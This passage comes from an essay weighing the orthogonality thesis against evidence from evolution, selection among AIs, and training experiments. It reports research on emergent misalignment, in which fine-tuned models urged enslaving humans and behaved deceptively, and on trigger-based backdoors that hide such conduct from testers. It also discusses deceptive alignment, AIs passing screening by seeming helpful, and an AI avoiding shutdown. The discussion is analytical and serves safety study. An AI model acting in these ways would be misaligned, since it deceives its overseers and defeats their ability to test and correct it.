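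Natural selection could have built in some knowledge so that our ancestors didn't have to learn it. Many animals have fixed action patterns, which they can carry out without understanding what they are for. A goose, for example, rolls a stray egg back into its nest this way. But to benefit from a desire for copies of its genes, a creature would have needed a concept of genes and the ability to predict what would spread them, all at once. A slightly stronger taste for ripe fruit was useful immediately, so selection could build up such proxy goals in small steps.

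The human case therefore counts against orthogonality within an architecture. If a brain like ours could work equally well with any final goal, a desire for copies of our genes should have done very well, because no desire is closer to what selection favours. Instead we have a collection of other desires. This is also evidence, as supporters of the thesis argue, that intelligent minds need not want what the process that made them favours.

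However, this is not conclusive evidence of a limit on what a brain can want. A human brain that wanted gene copies might work perfectly well, and selection may have had no path of small improvements that led to one. The *Minecraft* case has a similar gap, because it only shows which rewards are good for teaching a skill. A program that learned to play by getting rewards for exploring might later come to want only to win, and play just as well. So the argument from architecture is strong evidence about which goals a learning process can start from, but weaker evidence about which goals a competent mind can have.

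Yudkowsky can accept all of this, because the thesis as he states it requires only that, for any given goal, at least one possible agent has it, not that every architecture can have it. Finding architectures that work badly with some goals therefore doesn't refute the thesis. Taylor agrees that some orthogonal architecture may exist, but she thinks almost no architectures are orthogonal, so we can learn little about real agents from the thesis.

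Which of these points matters more depends on the question. One possible design for an unkind superintelligence is enough to refute the claim that every superintelligence must be kind. But a company can't predict what its own training method will produce by studying AIXI, or a planner whose goal a programmer can replace. It has to find out which goals that method can instil, and which of them make the resulting system more capable. The goals that make a system more capable may not be ones that anyone would choose. Exploring and collecting resources helped the program in *Minecraft*, but a powerful machine that valued resources for their own sake might take the ones that people need.

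## Whether selection favours some goals over others

Suppose people could build a mind around any goal. Some of these minds would be better than others at surviving and reproducing, and after enough time they might be nearly the only minds left. Their goals could then fall within a narrow range, even though every other pairing of intelligence and goal remained possible. This could happen without any mind discovering moral truths or changing what it wants, because minds with unhelpful goals would leave fewer successors.

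### How a small advantage adds up

Take a population with two types of creature, A and B, that differ in one goal. For every successor that a B leaves, an A leaves 1 + *s*. If A makes up a share *p* of the population, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each generation multiplies these odds by 1 + *s*. If A starts at 1 per cent, its odds are 1 to 99, and it reaches half the population when they are 1 to 1. The number of generations, *t*, is therefore given by

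(1 + *s*)ᵗ = 99, or *t* = ln 99 / ln(1 + *s*)

If A's advantage is 2 per cent, *t* is 4.595/0.0198, or about 232.

| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1 per cent to half | Time if a generation lasts 25 years | Time if a generation lasts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | 2,300 | 57,500 years | 6 years |
| 2 per cent | 232 | 5,800 years | 8 months |
| 20 per cent | 25 | 630 years | 25 days |

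Going from half to 99 per cent takes as long as reaching half did. Programs can copy themselves much faster than people can have children, so a change that would take humans thousands of years might take software months.

The calculation depends on four conditions: variation, inheritance, competition and time. If all the creatures had the same goal, there would be nothing to select. They must also pass their goals on. If 3 per cent of A's successors are Bs, A multiplies by only 1.02 × 0.97, or about 0.99, relative to B, and becomes rarer despite its advantage. They must compete for something limited, such as food or computer hardware, because otherwise A can become more common without B dying out. Finally, the advantage must last. If A has an advantage of 2 per cent for a hundred generations and a disadvantage of 2 per cent for the next hundred, it ends up slightly rarer than it began.

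Luck also matters while a type is rare. By a standard approximation in population genetics, a single creature with a 2 per cent advantage has only about a 4 per cent chance of founding a lasting line, because its few offspring may all die for reasons unrelated to that advantage.

Selection also acts only on creatures' behaviour. If an A and a B behave in the same way, they leave the same number of successors, even if they want different things, so *s* is zero. Much of the disagreement about artificial minds is over whether minds with different final goals would behave differently when survival was at stake.

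### Whether human goals are catching up

In most of Europe, fertility began to fall between 1880 and 1920, about five generations ago. In that time, an advantage of 2 per cent would take a type from 1 per cent of the population to only 1.1 per cent. But differences in family size can be much larger. People who have three children instead of two, and whose children do the same, have an advantage of 50 per cent. They would go from 1 per cent of the population to about 7 per cent in five generations, and to half in about eleven.

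How far this happens depends on how closely people's family sizes resemble their parents', and the resemblance is usually weak. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes an early study of the British upper classes, in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes was 0.21 among 1,000 pairs in which both women had long marriages, but 0.04 in a more mixed group of 4,418 pairs. In France, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that the link was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for women born in the 1960s, after allowing for social and economic differences. Most earlier studies of developed countries had found that the link was stable or growing.

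Even a weak resemblance between mothers and daughters in family size has some effect, because large families supply more of the next generation. Suppose four women have 0, 2, 2 and 4 children, an average of 2. Half of the eight children come from the largest family, so the average child comes from a family with 3 children. If daughters inherit 0.3 of their mothers' difference from the average, and nothing else changes, the next generation will average 2.3 children each. If they inherit only 0.1, the average will be 2.1.

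In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a model of world population in which fertility has a heritability of 0.3. Fertility starts to rise again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 if it is not heritable. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) object to the assumption in United Nations forecasts that fertility will settle near a long-term average in countries where it has already fallen, and they replace it with heritable fertility.

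In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) reply that family sizes also change for reasons unrelated to people's parents. In the model that Collins and Page use, each generation's fertility depends only on the previous generation's. The model therefore implies that average fertility should have been rising in developed countries for the past half-century, but it hasn't been. Arenberg and colleagues also examined 48 mostly poorer countries that account for 60 per cent of the world's births. In all but two, women born later had fewer children by the age of 30. When they divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence, fertility had fallen in every group, including those with the largest families.

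Selection could work fastest in a religious community that has very large families and keeps most of its children. The Amish in the United States and ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel are well-known candidates. Suppose women in such a community have three daughters each, 80 per cent of whom stay, while other women have 0.8 daughters. The community would then multiply by 2.4 in each generation. It would grow from 0.1 per cent of the population to more than half in seven generations, even though the daughters who leave add to the rest of the population.

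No community is certain to keep both its family size and its members for that long. Religious Americans as a whole have kept neither. Arenberg and colleagues report that religious and non-religious women born in the 1970s both had about 20 per cent fewer children than those born in the 1940s, and that the share of Americans who describe themselves as religious fell from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019. But most religious Americans don't live in closed communities, so they are a poor guide to what such a community will do.

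Let *F* be the average number of daughters born to women in a high-fertility group, and *q* the share of those daughters who grow up to have large families too. If nobody joins from outside, the group multiplies by *qF* in each generation, so it shrinks if *qF* is less than 1. In one of their examples, women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80 per cent of these daughters also have large families. Other women have 0.33 daughters on average, a quarter of whom switch to having large families. At these rates, the whole population declines.

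With these numbers, the population eventually shrinks by about 1.3 per cent per generation, even though about three-quarters of its members belong to the high-fertility group. So selection can make a tendency to have large families much more common without making the population grow. The example is a good answer to the claim that growth must return, but it doesn't show that human desires will stay as they are.

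*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes models by Kolk and colleagues in which low fertility lasts only if people keep inventing new ways of life that encourage small families. In these models, even if 80 per cent of people start out preferring small families, large ones take over when children copy their parents faithfully enough. Arenberg and colleagues show that low fertility can last without constant invention if many children of large families adopt an existing way of life that encourages small ones. Hanson finds it suspicious that selection did not visibly restore fertility during the centuries when the ancient Greek and Roman empires declined.

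Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) note in *Long-term population projections* that projections beyond 2100 are rare and that none had quantified a rebound from low fertility to replacement level, so they added scenarios in which this happens.

Today's low fertility can reasonably be called a lag in the sense that reliable contraception and long schooling are too new for selection to have had much effect on how people respond to them. But the word also implies that selection will eventually catch up, which it may not. Culture and technology have halved family sizes within a lifetime or two, and if they keep changing people's lives this quickly, selection will always be responding to past conditions.

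A full recovery in birth rates would also not show which desires had changed. A heritable tendency to have more children might come from a stronger desire for children, religious belief, a dislike of school or carelessness with contraceptives, none of which is a desire for copies of one's genes.

People can at least have that desire now that they know what genes are. A man who wanted above all to spread copies of his genes could donate sperm to every clinic that would take him, and might have far more descendants than an ordinary father. If a heritable tendency towards this goal appeared, selection might favour it. But a strong love of children could spread almost as well, and far more of it already exists for selection to act on.

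### Minds that want to exist and minds that want to think

Anthony Berglas claims in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* that every agent has only one final goal, which is to exist. On his view, an apple tree makes apples because people look after trees that do, and a paperclip-making AI makes paperclips because its owners would otherwise turn it off. He imagines several such AIs that have escaped human control. One loses its goal through a programming error and just goes on existing. It no longer uses resources to make paperclips, so it gradually displaces the others. He compares an AI's original goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which may stay upright for a long time but won't return to that position once it has fallen.

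If Berglas means that every agent now wants to exist, he confuses why something exists with a goal that it has. Selection helps explain why apple trees exist, but an apple tree doesn't want anything. A commenter points out that some people kill themselves, die for strangers or choose celibacy. Berglas answers that such behaviour is rare, but even rare cases refute a claim about every agent. He could say that a martyr is pursuing existence in heaven, but if "existence" can mean that, the claim tells us almost nothing about what an agent will do. His argument works better as a forecast that, after enough competition, the remaining agents will be good at surviving.

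The philosopher Nick Land thinks that survival, resources and better thinking, which Bostrom treats as instrumental goals, are the only final goals that matter, and that the greatest of them is intelligence. He predicts that an AI that devotes itself entirely to becoming more intelligent will outcompete one that has to serve some outside purpose. If he is right, the surviving minds that want intelligence will also tend to have the most of it, so intelligence and goals will not be statistically independent.

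Land changes the story of Gandhi's pill to suit this view. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi much more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land thinks that anyone who refuses is trusting something above intelligence, and that minds that refuse will lose to those that accept. Wei Dai objects that Gandhi has more than two choices. Gandhi could look for a way to become more intelligent that puts his values at less risk, or first work out what it would mean to preserve them.

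*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, gives a more careful version of Land's argument. It accepts the possibility claim and agrees that a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it. But it disputes the idea that a mind which reflects on itself and keeps improving itself would stay devoted to something as trivial as paperclips. It argues that in a rich environment with competitors, goals that involve understanding the world and keeping one's options open would have "a systematic Darwinian advantage".

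### Whether a strange goal is a handicap

Berglas's faulty AI wins only because its rivals keep making paperclips. Suppose each rival uses 2 per cent of its resources to make paperclips in every period and puts the rest into growth. An AI that puts everything into growth then has an advantage of about 2 per cent per period and will take over. But a paperclip maximiser that understood this would stop making paperclips until it had beaten its rivals, because it would make more paperclips in the end, and the faulty AI would have no advantage over it.

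The most important reply to the argument from selection is that an agent with almost any goal can pursue survival, resources and knowledge as a means, and compete just as hard as an agent that wants them for their own sake. One commenter on Berglas's post explains that the outcome depends on how patient the agents are. An AI that cares much more about having paperclips today than in a hundred years will lose to a more patient rival, and so will an impatient AI that wants power.

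If the competition never ends, however, the patient paperclip maximiser never makes its paperclips, and an observer couldn't tell it from an AI that wanted only to exist. Its goal also stops affecting what it does, so selection no longer removes copies in which the goal has changed. Animals that live in dark caves often lose their sight for a similar reason.

How serious this is depends on how accurately the AI copies itself. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of having a corrupted goal, about 10 per cent of lines will still have the original goal after 232 generations. If the chance is one in a million, more than 99.9 per cent will. Programs can check a copy against the original, so an AI that cared about its goal could probably make such errors very rare.

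Some commenters on *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* think that guarding a goal so closely would be a disadvantage, since an AI might need to let its values vary to keep up with changing rivals. But a paperclip maximiser can change its strategy without changing its goal. One commenter observes that an AI's values will keep drifting until they happen to be ones that guard against drift. If so, selection favours stable goals, largely regardless of what those goals are.

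The 2026 essay argues that even a patient AI might be at a disadvantage because of what the author calls "the compute penalty of a dumb goal". A paperclip maximiser has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its theory of physics changes. It has to keep wanting paperclips after discovering that an accident in its training made it want them. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable, while competing with rivals that have none of these burdens.

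There may well be some penalty, but nobody has measured it, and the argument depends on its size. If it is one part in a million per generation, a rival without the penalty will take about 4.6 million generations to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. The maximiser could also put off most of the work by gathering matter and energy first, and deciding which pieces of wire count as paperclips only when it was ready to make some.

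An AI that wanted intelligence for its own sake would also have to keep reinterpreting its goal, and the concept of intelligence may be harder to keep fixed than the concept of a paperclip. Intelligence has many dimensions, so the AI would have to decide whether getting better at mathematics made up for getting worse at predicting people, and it might have to reconsider whenever its theory of intelligence changed.

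The penalty would also do little to weaken Yudkowsky's claim that wanting paperclips for their own sake adds no difficulty, because an AI hired to make paperclips would have to reinterpret its task in the same way. Wanting them for their own sake would add only the effort of protecting the goal from changes.

The essay cites the Large Hadron Collider and rocket launches as signs that intelligence transforms the goals it serves. A drive to explore the next valley has led people to map the radiation left over from the early universe. The objection that rockets are only a new way of showing off supports this view, according to the essay, because a crude drive does not stay crude once it has general intelligence to work with.

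This is a good description of how human interests have broadened, but it doesn't show that selection favoured the change. According to Kaplan and colleagues, many people who spend years in education have fewer children than they wanted. A love of physics may therefore be a reproductive disadvantage in today's populations. Societies with good physicists may do better, but they can get that benefit by paying a small number of physicists, without everyone coming to love knowledge for its own sake.

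*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes a different handicap. A game of chess has about 60 turns with about 30 possible moves at each, which makes roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Real life has even more possibilities. No agent can examine them all, so it needs a way to pick out the relevant ones, and animals use values for this. Francis Heylighen, who wrote the paper, infers that an AI with one overriding goal would be unable to narrow down the possibilities, and could never become capable enough to be a threat.

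But chess programs beat the best human players with a single goal, and they examine only a small fraction of those sequences. They use rules of thumb, or judgements learned from many games, to pick out positions likely to lead to a win. An agent does need a sense of what is relevant, but it can have one without a second set of final goals.

### One dominant mind, or billions of simple ones

The first superintelligent AI might have no competitors, and so might not be subject to selection. One commenter on Berglas's post expects that an AI with even a few days' head start would move quickly to stop others from arising. Another commenter says that if we met an AI that had already crossed the universe, its goals would have to be compatible with surviving the journey, whereas a newly built AI could want almost anything, because selection hasn't had time to act on it.

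Berglas doubts that a single dominant AI would be stable. It would run on many computers and have many parts, which he expects to compete. If one part developed a better program for proving theorems, for example, the others would adopt it and the old program would in effect die out. But here the AI is choosing its own parts, and it will choose the ones that best serve the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser with a better theorem prover is better at making paperclips. Selection would threaten its goal only if some part could spread against the interests of the whole, as a cancer does.

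The 2026 essay takes the possibility of a single dominant AI very seriously but argues that such an AI couldn't stop thinking once it had won. It would need a lot of intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and keep control of any copies it made. But an AI can use high intelligence to guard its paperclips, so the need for intelligence is no reason to expect its goal to change. Distance might be a bigger problem. If the AI spread to other stars, messages between its copies would take years, and the copies might diverge and begin to compete.

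Competition might also favour minds that are not very intelligent. A commenter on the essay notes that ants are very successful but not clever. Small programs that copy themselves quickly, using few resources, and adopt useful techniques from one another might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The essay's author replies that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

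Bacteria are a harder case for the author. They have evolved resistance to antibiotics in a few decades, despite being far less intelligent than the people who design the drugs. Fast copying can make up for much lower intelligence. Suppose a sophisticated AI can make a thousand copies of itself in 30 days, while a simple program doubles every day. By then the simple program will have about a billion descendants, if there are enough computers to run them. The sophisticated AI might still win by locking the simple program out of those computers, but it would have to do so early.

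More intelligence may not be worth the resources it takes. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* points out that improving a mind takes time and computing power, which an agent could instead use to pursue its goals directly or to get better sensors. If each improvement takes more resources than the last and helps less, selection will favour minds that stop improving at some level. This counts against Land's forecast more than Berglas's, since a simple mind that spreads is as good at existing as a clever one.

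### When people do the selecting

Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection could shape AIs long before any of them escapes human control. He claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens safety measures. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on this work, argues that AI development already meets the conditions for selection, since many developers make many different AIs and competition between them determines which characteristics spread.

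An AI's traits are "selfish" in Hendrycks's sense if they expand the influence of AIs at the expense of humans, whatever the AI wants. An AI manager that lays off thousands of workers would be selfish in this sense, even if it saw nothing wrong with doing so. So would an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that are harder to understand, because people would then have less control. Hendrycks's forecast is therefore compatible with the AIs having almost any final goals, including a sincere wish to please their employers.

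Heylighen expects selection to have nearly the opposite effect. Living things die unless they keep finding energy and repairing themselves, so they evolved a drive to survive and to beat their rivals. An AI has no such drive, he says, because data centre staff keep it running and its power supply plays no part in its decisions. People keep AIs that are useful to them, which should make AIs submissive. He worries that AIs will be too eager to please and will encourage people with dangerous delusions.

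He is right that selection by users differs from selection in the wild. Dogs are much friendlier than wolves because people chose which animals to breed. But his own example of the flattering chatbot shows that people can select something that harms them. A company may also keep a profitable AI that harms people who aren't its customers. And an AI without an inherited drive to survive could still try to avoid being turned off, since it can't finish a task if it isn't running.

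Developers can do a lot to counteract an AI's natural advantage. Suppose a selfish type of AI would leave 1 + *s* successors for each one that its rivals left, but developers detect and discard a share *d* of the selfish ones in each generation. The selfish type will then spread only if

(1 + *s*)(1 − *d*) > 1

Developers can just stop a goal with a 2 per cent selective advantage from spreading by discarding 2 per cent of the AIs that have it, but they have to discard more than a third if the advantage is 50 per cent. They can also change an AI's behaviour directly through training, which adjusts a single system step by step and doesn't require a population of rivals.

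But developers can discard only the selfish AIs they recognise. An AI that expands its influence while seeming helpful will pass their screening, so careless screening may favour AIs that are good at seeming helpful. Developers who are racing one another also have less time to screen. Hendrycks thinks global coordination could remove the competition that drives this selection, but acknowledges that it would have to be unprecedented.

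The argument from selection mainly affects the likely-outcome claim, and how much depends on how long AIs have been competing. An AI that has just finished training has whatever goals the training gave it. If AIs then compete for hundreds of generations without human control, the survivors will probably act as if they valued survival and resources, though these may still be means to very different ends.

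### What would change the author's mind

The 2026 essay lists five observations that would count against its position. One would be that increasingly capable AIs keep pursuing exactly what their training rewarded, even as their understanding of the world changes radically. Another would be that AIs able to modify themselves protect the goals they started with and don't drift towards gaining more options. A third would be that agents that aim at intelligence regularly lose in complex environments to agents with narrow, rigid goals. A fourth, which the essay describes as strong evidence, would be that reflection doesn't unsettle narrow goals, in humans or in AIs. Finally, a single AI might lock in a trivial goal before selection could act, which would make the view "much less comforting" even if it were true in the long run.

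The author deserves credit for listing these observations, but some of them would be hard to interpret. One sympathetic commenter has trouble making the essay's claim concrete enough to bet on. If an AI spent all its time gathering knowledge and resources, the author could say that it had come to value them for their own sake, while a supporter of the orthogonality thesis could say that it was gathering them to make paperclips later.

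Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by offering the AI a large, certain and final increase in the number of paperclips, on condition that it never became any more intelligent. An AI that wanted paperclips would accept if the offer was better than anything it could achieve by itself, and an AI that wanted intelligence would refuse. The test would work only if the AI believed the offer and didn't know that the researchers were testing its goals.

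Simulations could test whether agents that aim at intelligence tend to outcompete agents with other goals. Researchers could give some programs the goal of collecting a particular object and others the goal of improving their predictions, then let both kinds copy themselves and compete for memory. The result would depend heavily on the simulated world. If it changed often and in ways a good predictor could anticipate, the programs that aim at better predictions might do well. If it stayed much the same, or changed at random, extra intelligence would waste memory.

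## What experiments on trained AI systems add

AI developers can train a system, change one thing, such as the data or the reward, and train it again, which nobody can do with human evolution. But many people formed their expectations about what AIs will want by comparing training with evolution, and how much these experiments add depends partly on how good that comparison is.

### Why training might resemble evolution

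Developers train a neural network instead of writing its abilities by hand. The network contains an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters. A method called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's errors, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce those errors. After enough repetitions, the network does its task well, although nobody chose how it does it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare developers to natural selection rather than to engineers in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

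Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for this comparison in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is a "base optimizer", which searches for parameters that do well on a "base objective", such as reward. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, it is called a "mesa-optimizer" and its objective is called a "mesa-objective". In the human case, natural selection is the base optimizer, fitness is roughly the base objective, and human brains are mesa-optimizers with objectives of their own.

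Their example of how the two objectives could differ is a program that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The program gets a reward for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, so training can't distinguish them. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the program may still find its way skilfully, but to the red objects rather than to the doors its trainers intended it to reach.

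Hubinger and colleagues relied little on the comparison with evolution. In a footnote, they say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny and call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

Soares relies on it more heavily in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities start to work far outside the situations its training covered, but its good behaviour does not. He argues that this would happen because very different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so many kinds of training draw capable systems towards similar ways of thinking, but nothing comparable draws them towards the objective we would prefer, which he calls a "free parameter". Steve Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes a similar argument from Yudkowsky. In this argument, training corrects false beliefs because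 they lead to failed predictions, but it does not correct a bad goal that produces good behaviour throughout training, because such a goal causes no errors there.

This is an argument for the likely-outcome claim, and Soares thinks current AIs' good behaviour does little to weaken it. He says that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that an enhanced chimpanzee would be no more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up hunger and eat only for the sake of fitness. He admits that, inconveniently, people who doubt his view now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. Because he expects little further warning, the quality of the evolutionary evidence matters more.

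### Two levels of learning, or one

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that natural selection and gradient descent act on different things. Selection changes genomes, which help to build brains that then learn throughout a person's life. If a brain makes two small changes a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion changes for every step of selection. When the person dies, what the brain learned is lost, except for what the person passed on through culture. Gradient descent instead directly adjusts the network that people will use.

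Pope also thinks that ancestral and modern people are the results of different training runs, because a modern child's brain learns from modern surroundings from birth. Pope therefore rejects the usual account of how humans responded to ice cream and contraception, which is that evolution trained us in one environment and we now live in another. In Pope's view, the mismatch between human values and fitness is an easily predicted result of a two-level process and provides no evidence about AIs.

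He compares anyone who worries about AI because of evolution to a car maker who worries that its cars will explode because a rival's did. The rival turns out to have used landmines as hubcaps. Once we know why something went wrong and that the cause is absent from our own case, the precedent should no longer worry us.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from precedent, since the details always differ. The reply has a point, because part of the cause may be present in both cases. The program that runs to red objects learned directly by trial and reward, with no genome involved. It could go wrong because two goals led to the same behaviour in training, much as our ancestors' tastes led to behaviour that also increased their fitness. So Pope's argument is a good reason not to infer from humans how often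 or how badly trained AIs will depart from what their trainers intended, but it is not a reason to think they won't.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. His earlier *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) sets out the usual comparison between gradient descent editing a program that plays Pac-Man and natural selection editing the brain's algorithm. He prefers to compare a genome to the code programmers write for a learning system, and a human life to the system's training. He then imagines a designer called Ev who built human brains 100,000 years ago and wanted people to have high genetic fitness. She gave them a powerful ability to learn, along with drives such as hunger and a dislike of pain. She tested them in Africa, was satisfied, and left them alone until 2025.

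When Ev returns, she finds people eating ice cream, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Although she designed all their drives, she could not have predicted this in detail, because people had invented many things that were not in her test. Byrnes takes this as a warning for developers, whose AIs may also invent new options for themselves.

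Developers can examine a network's internal workings, test it in artificial surroundings and correct it while it is in use, which Ev did not do. Byrnes doubts that tests before release can give much confidence about an AI that keeps learning, for the same reason that Ev's test failed. He thinks close supervision would help more, if people can keep it up.

### Dogs, friends and genomes

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, proposes that dogs are a better precedent for AI than humans are. AI developers decide what text a model learns from and what behaviour earns a reward, much as breeders decide which animals reproduce. People bred dogs to get on with people, and most modern breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked. Developers also have an advantage over breeders, because a language model can describe well what its developers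 want from it, while a dog has no innate idea of what humans want from a companion.

The essay concedes that a model can understand this without caring about it, and that superintelligent dogs might be dangerous because they might replace us with owners who loved them more. But it usefully corrects the argument from fitness. People who complain that humans don't want to maximise their fitness are, in effect, complaining that an AI doesn't want to maximise its reward. Developers need their AIs to behave well, including in new situations, whether or not the AIs want reward. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* likewise points out that, if the comparison worked, it would imply that AIs will not want to minimise the measure of error that their trainers used.

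Yudkowsky and Soares accept that selection and gradient descent differ greatly, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book, they argue that the differences make kindness less likely in AIs. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, so it can't hold detailed instructions for every social situation, including when to fake friendship. Seeming to be a good friend helped our ancestors survive, and the simplest way for genes to achieve this was to build people who really were good friends.

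A large AI model can store far more information than the human genome. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much as the genome. Gradient descent can therefore store a vast number of conversational habits in the model without having to find the simple solution of real friendship.

This suggestion is interesting, but nobody has shown that people are kind because the genome is small. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that lions, which also have small genomes, routinely kill one another's cubs. The argument also makes humans weaker evidence about AI, because the more the process that shaped us differs from training, the less we can infer from our indifference to gene copies about what training will produce. A speaker in *The Standard Analogy* says the differences are irrelevant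 to the moral he draws, but he needs to show that the moral depends only on what the two processes have in common.

### Changing conduct while ability stays much the same

Researchers can now test some of this directly by copying a trained model, giving each copy a little further training on different material, and seeing whether the copies come to behave as if they had different goals. The copies share an architecture and nearly everything they know, so comparing them comes much closer to varying the goal alone than comparing a saint with a murderer, who differ in many other ways.

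In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned, or further trained, several language models on examples of an assistant writing computer code with security flaws and not telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the fine-tuned models then said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

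The team published another paper on the subject in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). Nature Asia's Japanese summary gives the main figures for GPT-4o.

| | Insecure code | Misaligned answers to selected unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Rarely | 0 per cent |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | More than 80 per cent of the time | About 20 per cent |

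This is helpful but limited evidence for the possibility claim. A small amount of extra training was enough to change GPT-4o's conduct, so its abilities did not guarantee that it would treat people well. Someone who thinks only much more intelligent minds converge on good goals can accept this result.

The figures also aren't evidence that the fine-tuned model had a single malicious final goal. It gave acceptable answers about four times out of five, and an agent that really wanted AI to enslave humanity would have done better to hide it. The model behaved more like a person whose character had worsened in many ways at once than like a paperclip maximiser.

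In one control, the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and fine-tuning did not produce the wider misconduct. Flawed code alone therefore isn't enough to cause it. It seems to matter whether the assistant in the examples is deceiving someone or helping them. According to Nature Asia, the researchers suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that type of behaviour and so encourages it in other tasks, but how it spreads is still unclear.

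In these models, changing one habit altered many others. This fits poorly with the picture of a planner with a replaceable goal, and with Armstrong's suggestion of editing a single goal in a charity worker's mind. It is evidence that trainers cannot set each of a model's values separately, at least with this architecture and method. But it shows a connection between different kinds of bad conduct, and the orthogonality thesis is about the connection between goals and intelligence. The thesis could still hold if a mind's vices came together at every level of intelligence.

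The misconduct also spreads unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some questions bring out much more of it than others. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read each question before narrow fine-tuning, and could partly predict from this how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This worked both for models that had been through only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and for versions later trained as assistants. So what a model learned earlier seems to influence where the new misconduct appears.

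Zhang and colleagues also varied the training schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow task just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. They then compared how fine-tuning changed a model's internal activity on the training examples and on the unrelated questions. The changes overlapped to a moderate or high degree, so the network seems to make partly the same adjustment in both cases.

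The results are mixed evidence for the likely-outcome claim. Betley and colleagues did not expect training on code to produce opinions about enslaving humanity, so training can leave a model with conduct that nobody intended. But the models moved towards a recognisable kind of human villainy, which appears in much of the text they learned from, rather than towards an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips or counting sand.

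Researchers could adapt this design to test the no-extra-cost claim too. A model that writes insecure code because a user asks for it is like Yudkowsky's hired worker, and a model that does so unasked behaves more like an agent with the goal itself. If the claim is true, the second model should be able to do the job at least as well as the first. Researchers would have to compare how skilfully the two models hid the flaws and whether either had become worse at other difficult tasks.

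### Conduct that depends on a trigger

In a further experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code only when a prompt contained a trigger. These models showed the wider misconduct only when the trigger was present, so someone testing them without knowing the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

Suppose such a model gives a bad answer to 20 per cent of prompts that contain the trigger, and that one ordinary prompt in a million contains it. A tester who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 0.2 per cent chance of seeing a bad answer (10,000 × 0.000001 × 0.2 = 0.002). A tester who knows the trigger and includes it in 20 prompts has about a 99 per cent chance.

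Hubinger and colleagues have terms for what such a tester can and can't observe. A system's "behavioural objective" is the one its conduct appears to serve, and its "mesa-objective" is the one it actually uses to choose between plans. Two systems that have behaved the same way in every test so far can have different mesa-objectives, and a system that doesn't search through plans has none. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a "deceptively aligned" AI, which does what its trainers reward only because this serves some other objective. The trigger for such an AI to behave differently would be good evidence that nobody could correct it any more.

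The trigger experiment shows that good conduct in many tests is weak evidence about conduct in a situation the tests left out. It doesn't show that AIs become deceptive in this way by themselves, because the researchers put the trigger there. A model can also respond to the trigger without having any plan, just as a dog can learn to bark only at people in uniform.

A model's final goal is harder to identify when the same network, with the same parameters and abilities, behaves well or badly depending on a few words in the prompt. We could credit the model with one complicated goal that refers to those words, with two sets of goals, or with only habits and no final goals. The orthogonality thesis assumes that a mind has final goals, and it is unclear how well this describes current language models.

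### Do more capable models want the same things?

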